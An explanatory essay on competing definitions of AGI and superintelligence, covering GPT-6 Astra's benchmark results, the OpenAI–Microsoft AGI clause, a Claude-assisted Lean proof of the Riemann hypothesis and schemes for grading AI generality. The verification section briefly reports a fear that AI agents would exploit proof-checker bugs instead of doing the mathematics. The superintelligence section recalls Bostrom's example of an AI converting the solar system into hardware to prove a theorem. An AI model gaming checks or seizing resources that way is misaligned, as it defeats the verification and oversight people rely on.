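- **LLMs have no bodies.** Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to them by radio.
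- **LLMs have no goals of their own.** They accept this, but compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions accurately.
- **LLMs make things up.** So do people, who have false memories and assert them confidently.
- **LLMs need far more data than children do.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

In their last answer, they reject Chollet's definition outright. For Chollet, the player who needed one year has shown more intelligence, even if the two would draw every game.

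Philosophers disputed these answers within days, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Will Conner thought the treatment of goals far too quick. He argued that a general intelligence plausibly must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and that the Oracle does not answer this point. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet call it "anthropocentric bias" to demand a human ability such as controlling a body. Elisa Freschi objected to the chess comparison. She argued that an LLM learns from so much more data than a baby that the two must learn in different ways, with the baby recognising a pattern and the LLM relying on volume.

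Tim Maudlin revived a problem close to Searle's. In principle, a look-up table that stored a reply for every possible conversation could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Correct output therefore can't be what makes something intelligent. We infer that other people are intelligent partly because we know they produce their answers in roughly the way we do, and Maudlin denies that it is biased not to infer the same about a computer.

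The table is a sound counterexample to the idea that behaviour is all there is to intelligence, but it is weaker as an argument about LLMs. There are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible 100-character messages in an alphabet of 30, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. An LLM fits on a rack of computers, so it can't store an answer to every message and has to compute most of them. Maudlin responds that once an unintelligent system could do the job in principle, its size is an open question, and that LLMs are an example of a reasonably small one. The dispute is then over whether computing an answer is enough for intelligence, much as it was for Searle.

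*Nature* also published critical letters. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) warned that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that the known mechanism by which an LLM generates text sufficiently explains what it does, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. On this view, establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

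No computer program could ever pass that test, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. Vannacci's standard would also seem to imply that humans would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. And the mechanism of an LLM is known at only one level. Engineers know how the network calculates its next-word probabilities, but Bergen says that nobody has a detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

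The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, made a similar complaint about mistaking statistical approximation for intelligence, and added that Chen and colleagues had redefined AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also accuses them of switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable. The criticism has some merit, since AGI as Gubrud described it in 1997 could replace a person in practically any phase of industrial or military work, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that an LLM could run a mine. But the term has never had a single settled meaning for them to change. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford were already announcing AGI in 2023, because LLMs could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do.

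### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, and this time people who sell AI said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a little hesitant. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "we're into the AGI era now", and that Astra, the model before it or the next one might be the one to cross most people's threshold. He also called AGI "almost" blurry, and said that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise.

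"AGI has arrived," Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang wrote on X three days after the release. He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more chips in the same post, and that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

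The most cited evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. The games assume only very basic knowledge, so a model can't get far by recalling facts. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. ARC Prize also counts actions, and the human baseline for each level is the median number taken by the people who finished it.

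Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. A model doesn't automatically remember its earlier turns, so the harness determines what carries over. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The "provider adapter" uses OpenAI's own methods, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

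With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning-effort setting. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. This suggests Astra can usually work out the games but often fails to write down everything it will need later.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies' models, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%. That score is reasonable enough for a comparison with people, who had no notepad in ARC Prize's tests but whose ordinary memories carried over from one move to the next. In the interview, Brockman similarly treated it as a detail whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing things down, as long as it learns and adapts.

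With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but now says that Astra has surpassed people on its measure. Counting from the first move of the game, Astra does learn "as efficiently as a human can", but if its training counts as practice, it has had vastly more practice than any player. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, counts the training. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the entire internet and would have read far less than we have.

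ARC Prize considers Astra a major milestone but does not claim that it is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

A week after the release, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test. The society, an association of AGI researchers, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. In Turing's imitation game, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The Lovelace Test requires it to originate something that its designers can't explain. In the "coffee test", a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*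 says people often attribute this test to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Other proposals, such as DeepMind's Levels of AGI, are frameworks for grading AI systems.

The society found evidence on several abilities such tests are meant to measure, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. OpenAI's reported results were also uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, even with tools.

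The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. The result is some evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not evidence that Astra could have found the proof.

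Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up in 2024 for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Seven are things that competent people do or could learn to do: follow the plot of a new film, do the same with a new novel, write a biography without inventing facts, write a legal brief without inventing cases, pick up almost any new video game within hours, write more than 10,000 lines of working code from a plain description, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

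To reach eight, a system has to manage at least one of those three, and almost no human could pass. The list sets a higher bar than Chen and colleagues do, since they treat revolutionary discoveries as superhuman and don't require them for general intelligence. A system that did only the first seven tasks, all flawlessly, could count as AGI for them but not for Marcus, even if they agreed about everything it had done.

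At the other extreme, the consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, divides AGI into stages and thinks the first is now arriving. In that stage, a system acts effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is close to what Goertzel meant by narrow AI.

### What more evidence could settle

These disputes can be sorted by whether two people would still disagree after watching everything the system did. Conner and Chen would, because they both accept that LLMs wait for somebody to give them a task but disagree about whether a general intelligence may do that. Disagreements about whether it needs a body, and whether the cost of training should count, would also remain. Maudlin and Searle would go further and deny that any amount of watching could settle the question.

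Other disagreements are about facts. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra could test this by comparing it with an eight-year-old on simple tasks. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Other users could compare their experience with his on the first point, but testing the second would require someone to specify what a creative spark produces.

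The Charter's question is mostly factual once someone decides whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages. A researcher could then give a representative sample of paid work to Astra and to people, and compare the results. None of the benchmarks that the AGI Society cites covers anything close to such a sample. The closest is perhaps OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and on which OpenAI reports 72.6%. It leaves out every job that people do away from a desk.

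New results seldom end the argument, because what they show depends partly on how AGI is defined. If Walsh finds his trivial failure, Chen and colleagues can reply that general intelligence never required universal mastery. If Astra's successors pass the seven ordinary tasks on Marcus's list, he can point to the other three. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum, gleem quoted Marcus's first reaction to Astra, which was that it looked "pretty impressive" and seemed a genuine advance. Marcus could grant that and still reject Huang's announcement. Rebecca Johnson's objection is more basic. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

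### The AGI clause

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft needed a settled definition of AGI because money depended on it. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison has traced the history of the resulting clause, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Charter's definition was too vague to determine when that had happened. According to documents reported by the news site The Information in December 2024, the two companies had agreed a year earlier that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

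This financial criterion was measurable, but it had very little to do with intelligence. A program good only at choosing advertisements could in principle have met it, while a highly intelligent system too expensive to run at a profit would have failed.

OpenAI and Microsoft revised the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, but it would keep its licence to models and products until 2032, even after AGI.

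The latest version of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI dates from April 27, 2026, and the announcement by Microsoft (2026) doesn't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

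If OpenAI had declared AGI under the October terms and the panel had agreed, its payments to Microsoft would have stopped. By the time Brockman spoke of an AGI era in September, the payments no longer depended on AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed, but told Information Age that the term was not so meaningless to OpenAI, which he thinks needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

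## What would count as superintelligence

A superintelligence has to be far more capable than people, whereas AGI only has to match them. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" had to far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, requires slightly less breadth. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a machine could qualify despite being mediocre at a few things, such as judging poetry.

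Neither man put a number on "far" or "greatly". In chess, the Elo rating system could provide one. It predicts a player's average score per game as 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's lead in rating points. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882, and computer rating lists put the best engines at around 3600, so an engine should take about 98% of the points against him. This comparison is rough because the two sets of ratings come from separate pools of players. Most fields, such as diplomacy and medical research, have no such scale, so "greatly exceeds" is a matter of judgement there.

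Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a simulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects. Their combined performance, across many very general domains, has to vastly exceed that of anything that exists now, including human organisations.
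- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom compares the difference with the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee with 10,000 times as long to think would presumably still not invent algebra.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest of these to picture, because people can understand any example of a superhuman thought that a writer can explain.

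In some fields, the gap between AGI and superintelligence is narrower than it looks. Computers are already far better than people at arithmetic and recall, so a machine that only just qualified as AGI would match people in its weakest fields and be well ahead of them in others. To become a superintelligence, it would have to get well ahead of people in nearly all the remaining fields.

### Chess engines, companies and a million copies

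A chess engine isn't a superintelligence by either definition, because it is only good at chess. Bostrom does allow the word for a single field if the speaker states the restriction. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human engineers at engineering, and a chess engine is a chess superintelligence in the same sense. Stating the restriction matters because people tend to leave it out when the field is more impressive than chess.

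Companies and scientific communities are harder to exclude. Boeing can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do. In an essay of the late 1990s, Bostrom argued that such groups don't count because they aren't intellects and because a single brain beats them at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. His later category of collective superintelligence undermines the first reason, since it allows a group to qualify. It still excludes today's companies, because he sets the standard above every existing organisation. This also means that a machine could greatly outperform every individual physicist and still fall short of the physics community as a whole.

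Suppose a company runs a million AI systems, each as good as an average researcher and no faster. They work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so they do the work of about 4.2 million people. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. The company would increase the world's research effort by roughly half, which is enormous for one company but doesn't "vastly" exceed what already exists. If each system were also 100 times faster, they would do the work of 420 million researchers, and the case for calling them superintelligent would be much stronger.

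Adding workers helps only when they can divide the work. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, N equal workers can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/N). This limit is called Amdahl's law. If s is 5%, a million workers are at best just under 20 times as fast as one. Copies of the same system may also share blind spots, so the millionth copy probably contributes less than a new colleague with different training would.

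### The Riemann hypothesis

A real and much harder case came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Bostrom had used it in *Superintelligence*, where, according to Understanding AI, he imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

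The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum does not converge. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the remaining zeros have a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is about 38,000 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a trillion can't exceed about 1.1 million, and for larger numbers x it can't grow much faster than √x.

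Alpöge chose the approach. In his announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes a "toy setting" in which two quite different ideas gave a very simple proof of a celebrated weaker result. He writes that after he steered the work to a real setting that resembled the toy one, Claude "far outpaced me".

He gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A proof by Sergei Stepanov uses a function that is zero several times over at the same point, as x³ is at x = 0. Finding such repeated zeros involves differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. They chained the lifts so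 that each one mimicked a repetition. Claude suggested chaining √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

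It is unclear how much Claude could have done alone. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but had produced a new partial result as a by-product. Alpöge's steering might explain the improvement in November, but so might a better model, since he was using an internal version of Claude, as International Business Times reports in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

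### What the computer check establishes

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof also uses. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics maintained by Lean users. Two organisations that support this work, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the certificate.

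A proof in Lean can mislead people if the code proves something subtly different from the advertised theorem. To check for this, the communities took Mathlib's existing, expert-vetted definition of the Riemann hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A proof can also contain a hidden assumption. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and confirmed that all 175,187 modules compile without errors.

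The remaining danger was a bug in the checking software. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that some people feared an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being told to.

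Sutherland used Claude Code for his checks, but this does not make them circular, because Claude only ran the checkers, ordinary programs that give the same result whoever starts them. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported file. It is hard to see how the theorem could be false.

The check doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and mathematicians mostly wanted the explanation. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge apologised for having said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and called the claim a joke. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines within five days, so most of the original length was unnecessary.

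People have made some progress in understanding the argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained it in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties can conflict. For example, the only non-negative whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ and smaller than 2¹⁰⁰ is zero. Rubinstein's exposition was still incomplete in late November. Other people had produced versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with a lot of help from AI, and nobody had independently reviewed the whole argument. On December 2, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it leaves one necessary bound unproved.

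The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution but hasn't awarded the prize, and says it won't hurry. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, accepts that the proof is formally verified but treats "rigorous human understanding" as still to come. The prize rules require broad acceptance as well as correctness, though the institute's president told the BBC that they came from a "pre-AI era".

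### Which form of superintelligence it resembles

The proof would be evidence of quality superintelligence if Claude had an idea that no human could have had, and closer to the speed form if Claude only tried far more combinations of known ideas than people have time for. The neuroscientist Tony Zador takes the second view in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching far more moves than he could. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He adds that he is not a mathematician and that software generated his analysis automatically.

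The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's account, as Root.cz describes it, includes a surprising connection between prime numbers and elliptic curves. Mathematicians would admire such an insight in a colleague, and it would have little in common with Deep Blue's search. But people who can follow the connection could presumably have found it, given enough time. Until mathematicians have understood the whole proof, there is little reason to think Claude had ideas that humans could not have reached.

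Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to proving the theorem, without using AI. He had shared a draft proof of over 900 pages with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. thezvi reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, he will have matched Claude on this theorem, though more slowly.

### Musk, LeCun and Wang

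The day after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk credited the proof to superintelligence. He went further the next day, November 22, writing on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," which El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes in its headline. He was replying to a joke about the hypothesis affecting the value of an AI company, and his post didn't name the model he had in mind or offer further evidence.

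Musk's claim fails under both Good's definition and Bostrom's. A proof in number theory, however great, is evidence only of mathematical ability, and he cited no evidence that Claude is far ahead of the best lawyers, generals or novelists. He could have called Claude a mathematical superintelligence, in Bostrom's restricted sense. Even that would require showing that Claude is far better than the best mathematicians across the whole subject, preferably without one of them choosing its approach.

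Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the same day. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that there is still no "level-5" car, one that can drive itself in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while AI companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

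LeCun is right that Musk's claim is false, but his driving example alone doesn't prove it. Bostrom's definition allows a few gaps in ability, and Good's covers only intellectual activities, which may not include driving. LeCun's argument is stronger when he adds the examples of robots and cats, because much of what people and animals can do involves moving about and handling things. If those abilities count as cognitive, a machine that lacks them can't excel in "virtually all domains". Machines often struggle with what people find easy, a pattern called Moravec's paradox.

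His figure of 20 hours is about how quickly a system learns, which is a separate question. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. In any case, neither Good's nor Bostrom's definition requires fast learning. A machine that needed a billion hours of practice and then drove better than anyone would meet both definitions for driving, but would do badly on Chollet's measure of intelligence.

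Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, responded to the proof by predicting that AI could soon automate a large part of scientific research, including AI research, according to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, the notes to a French podcast. Automating AI research is the first step in most accounts of an intelligence explosion. But machines could take over researchers' work by merely equalling them, while collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform today's scientific community. Wang's prediction could therefore come true without superintelligence, although a large enough population of fast machine researchers would probably qualify.

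### Whether human ability is a ceiling

All three men assume that machines can in principle go well beyond people. The best reason to agree is that biology limits human intelligence in ways that don't apply to computers. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles. This ratio of about ten million greatly exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because tens of billions of neurons work at once and nobody knows how many processor steps are equivalent to one firing. Still, current chatbots write tens of words a second, while people speak two or three.

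People can hold only about four things in mind at once, and the size of their brains is limited because a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Engineers can give a computer more memory or build a bigger one. The largest advantage of machines may be that they can be copied. A surgeon takes about 30 years to grow up and train, and her skill is lost when she dies, whereas a company can copy a trained network in minutes. If one copy learns something by changing its parameters, the company can copy the new parameters too.

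Evolution produced a brain that runs on about 20 watts and was good enough for our ancestors to survive and have children. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that brain were also the most intelligent that physics allows. Chess engines and AlphaFold had already passed the best humans in their fields, and the Riemann proof makes it harder to argue that machines can do this only in games and data analysis.

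This is a good argument against the idea that human ability is a maximum. It doesn't show that anyone will build a superintelligence, or that larger language models would lead to one, and some critics give other reasons for thinking superintelligence is impossible. The points about speed, memory and copying mainly support the speed and collective forms. Many fast copies of a mediocre thinker may just produce more mediocre work, so quality superintelligence needs a separate argument. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that there are large differences in quality below the human level, but not how far they continue above it.

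Being smarter does not always help, either. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they ruin a forecast for next month, however clever the forecaster is. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than doctors may design a better trial to test whether a drug is safe to take for five years, but people would still have to take the drug for five years.

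## Whether narrow and general intelligence lie on one scale

People who ask how far AI is from AGI usually picture a line, with chess programs near the bottom, humans further up and superintelligence above them. Researchers disagree about whether there is such a line. There are three main views:

- One continuous scale. A single number can in principle rank any two systems, and a general system simply has a higher number than a narrow one. Legg and Hutter's formula works this way.
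- Several separate dimensions. It makes sense to rank systems on each ability, but often not overall, because one system is better at some things and worse at others. A general system is one that does well enough on every dimension.
- A difference in kind. General intelligence needs something that narrow systems lack completely, and making a narrow system better at its job doesn't supply it.

Suppose a model's score on a mathematics exam rises from 60% to 90%. If narrow and general intelligence lie on one scale, the model is now closer to AGI. If they differ along several dimensions, it is closer only if mathematics was one of its weak points. If they differ in kind, the higher score may have nothing to do with AGI.

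### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid called Levels of AGI instead of a ladder that mixes breadth with performance. Its rows grade performance. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

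| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not graded | calculator software | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT and its rivals in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none in 2023 |
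| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none in 2023; this would be superintelligence |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right, so the chatbots counted as Emerging AGI.

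The grid helps clarify some disputes about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who announced its arrival in 2023, were using the term for what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. Legg's own definition fits Competent AGI, and the one in OpenAI's Charter fits Exceptional AGI. People can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they are using the term for different rows of the grid.

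From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A program's written English, for example, is compared only with that of literate, fluent people. This makes Competent AGI a surprisingly high standard. An average lawyer is far below the 50th percentile of chemists at chemistry or of programmers at programming. If the tasks include many professional ones, no human would count as Competent.

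Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks belong on the list or how many a system has to pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of several AGI definitions, praises the grid for making generality explicit, but notes that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that the grid has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks.

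The bottom row is also odd because it records whether something is AI, not how well it performs. A calculator sits at Level 0 even though it is better at arithmetic than anyone alive. Above that row, the grid treats performance as a continuous scale but generality as a choice between two categories.

### Grading breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected to the two boxes. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is. They propose six levels:

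- G.0: The system can't do a task in any domain.
- G.1: It masters one task, such as a single game, but can't transfer the ability even to closely related ones. AlphaGo is an example.
- G.2: It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games. Waymo's driverless car belongs here, because driving combines many related tasks.
- G.3: It works successfully in several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level.
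- G.4: It works successfully in most domains of human thought.
- G.5: It can do every cognitive task that humans can.

These levels are useful for some cases that are hard to classify. Each trained AlphaZero network plays one game and is at G.1, while the training method is closer to G.2. DeepMind's grid puts both in the narrow column.

But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels require "mastery" or successful operation without specifying how well a system must perform. This is partly why ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same rating. According to Lassiter and Bent's comparison of the two schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades systems by the number and variety of tasks they master, while the other grades them by their minimum performance.

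Both schemes must set a level of performance before they can measure breadth. If a system matches the median skilled adult on 90% of tasks, reaches the 90th percentile on 50%, and beats everyone on 10%, its breadth is 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the standard. A complete description of its generality is a curve showing the share of tasks it can do at each level of performance. Two systems' curves can cross, and if one system is broader at the median standard and the other at the expert standard, there is no fact about which is more general.

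Systems are even harder to rank on a single scale when other properties are considered. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy, meaning how far a system can act without outside direction. They rate AlphaGo as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general. They rate the Waymo car as the most autonomous of their four examples but less general than both chatbots.

### Ten domains and one score

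*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities and tests models on each. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is deliberately lower than the combined skills of all such adults and so avoids the problem of the lawyer who fails at chemistry. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, who disputes most claims that AGI has arrived.

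Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory has general intelligence at the top, a layer of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted each of the ten broad abilities at 10% and adapted tests that psychologists use on people.

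| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

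GPT-5's most striking result is its zero for storing new memories. The tests check, for example, whether a model can recall a shopping list from earlier in the day, or the ending of a draft novel the user showed it the day before. GPT-5 also scored zero for adaptation, a small part of the reasoning domain. In one test of adaptation, people sort cards by an unstated rule, which they have to work out from being told only "right" or "wrong".

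GPT-5's score for speed looks too low for a computer. It got three points for reading, writing and simple sums. It got none for the other seven tests, which include reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse, because it handled images, sound and pointers slowly. Grouping these tests into one domain makes sense for people, because those who are fast at one simple task tend to be fast at others, but the tasks are very different for a machine.

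Full marks in a domain also mean less than the domain's name suggests. One of the writing tasks is a paragraph about the benefits of regular exercise, and the mathematics stops at calculus. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, had warned that researchers name benchmarks after the skill they hope to test, such as reading comprehension, and the public then hears that computers read better than people. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this problem by defining tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so that passing a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient.

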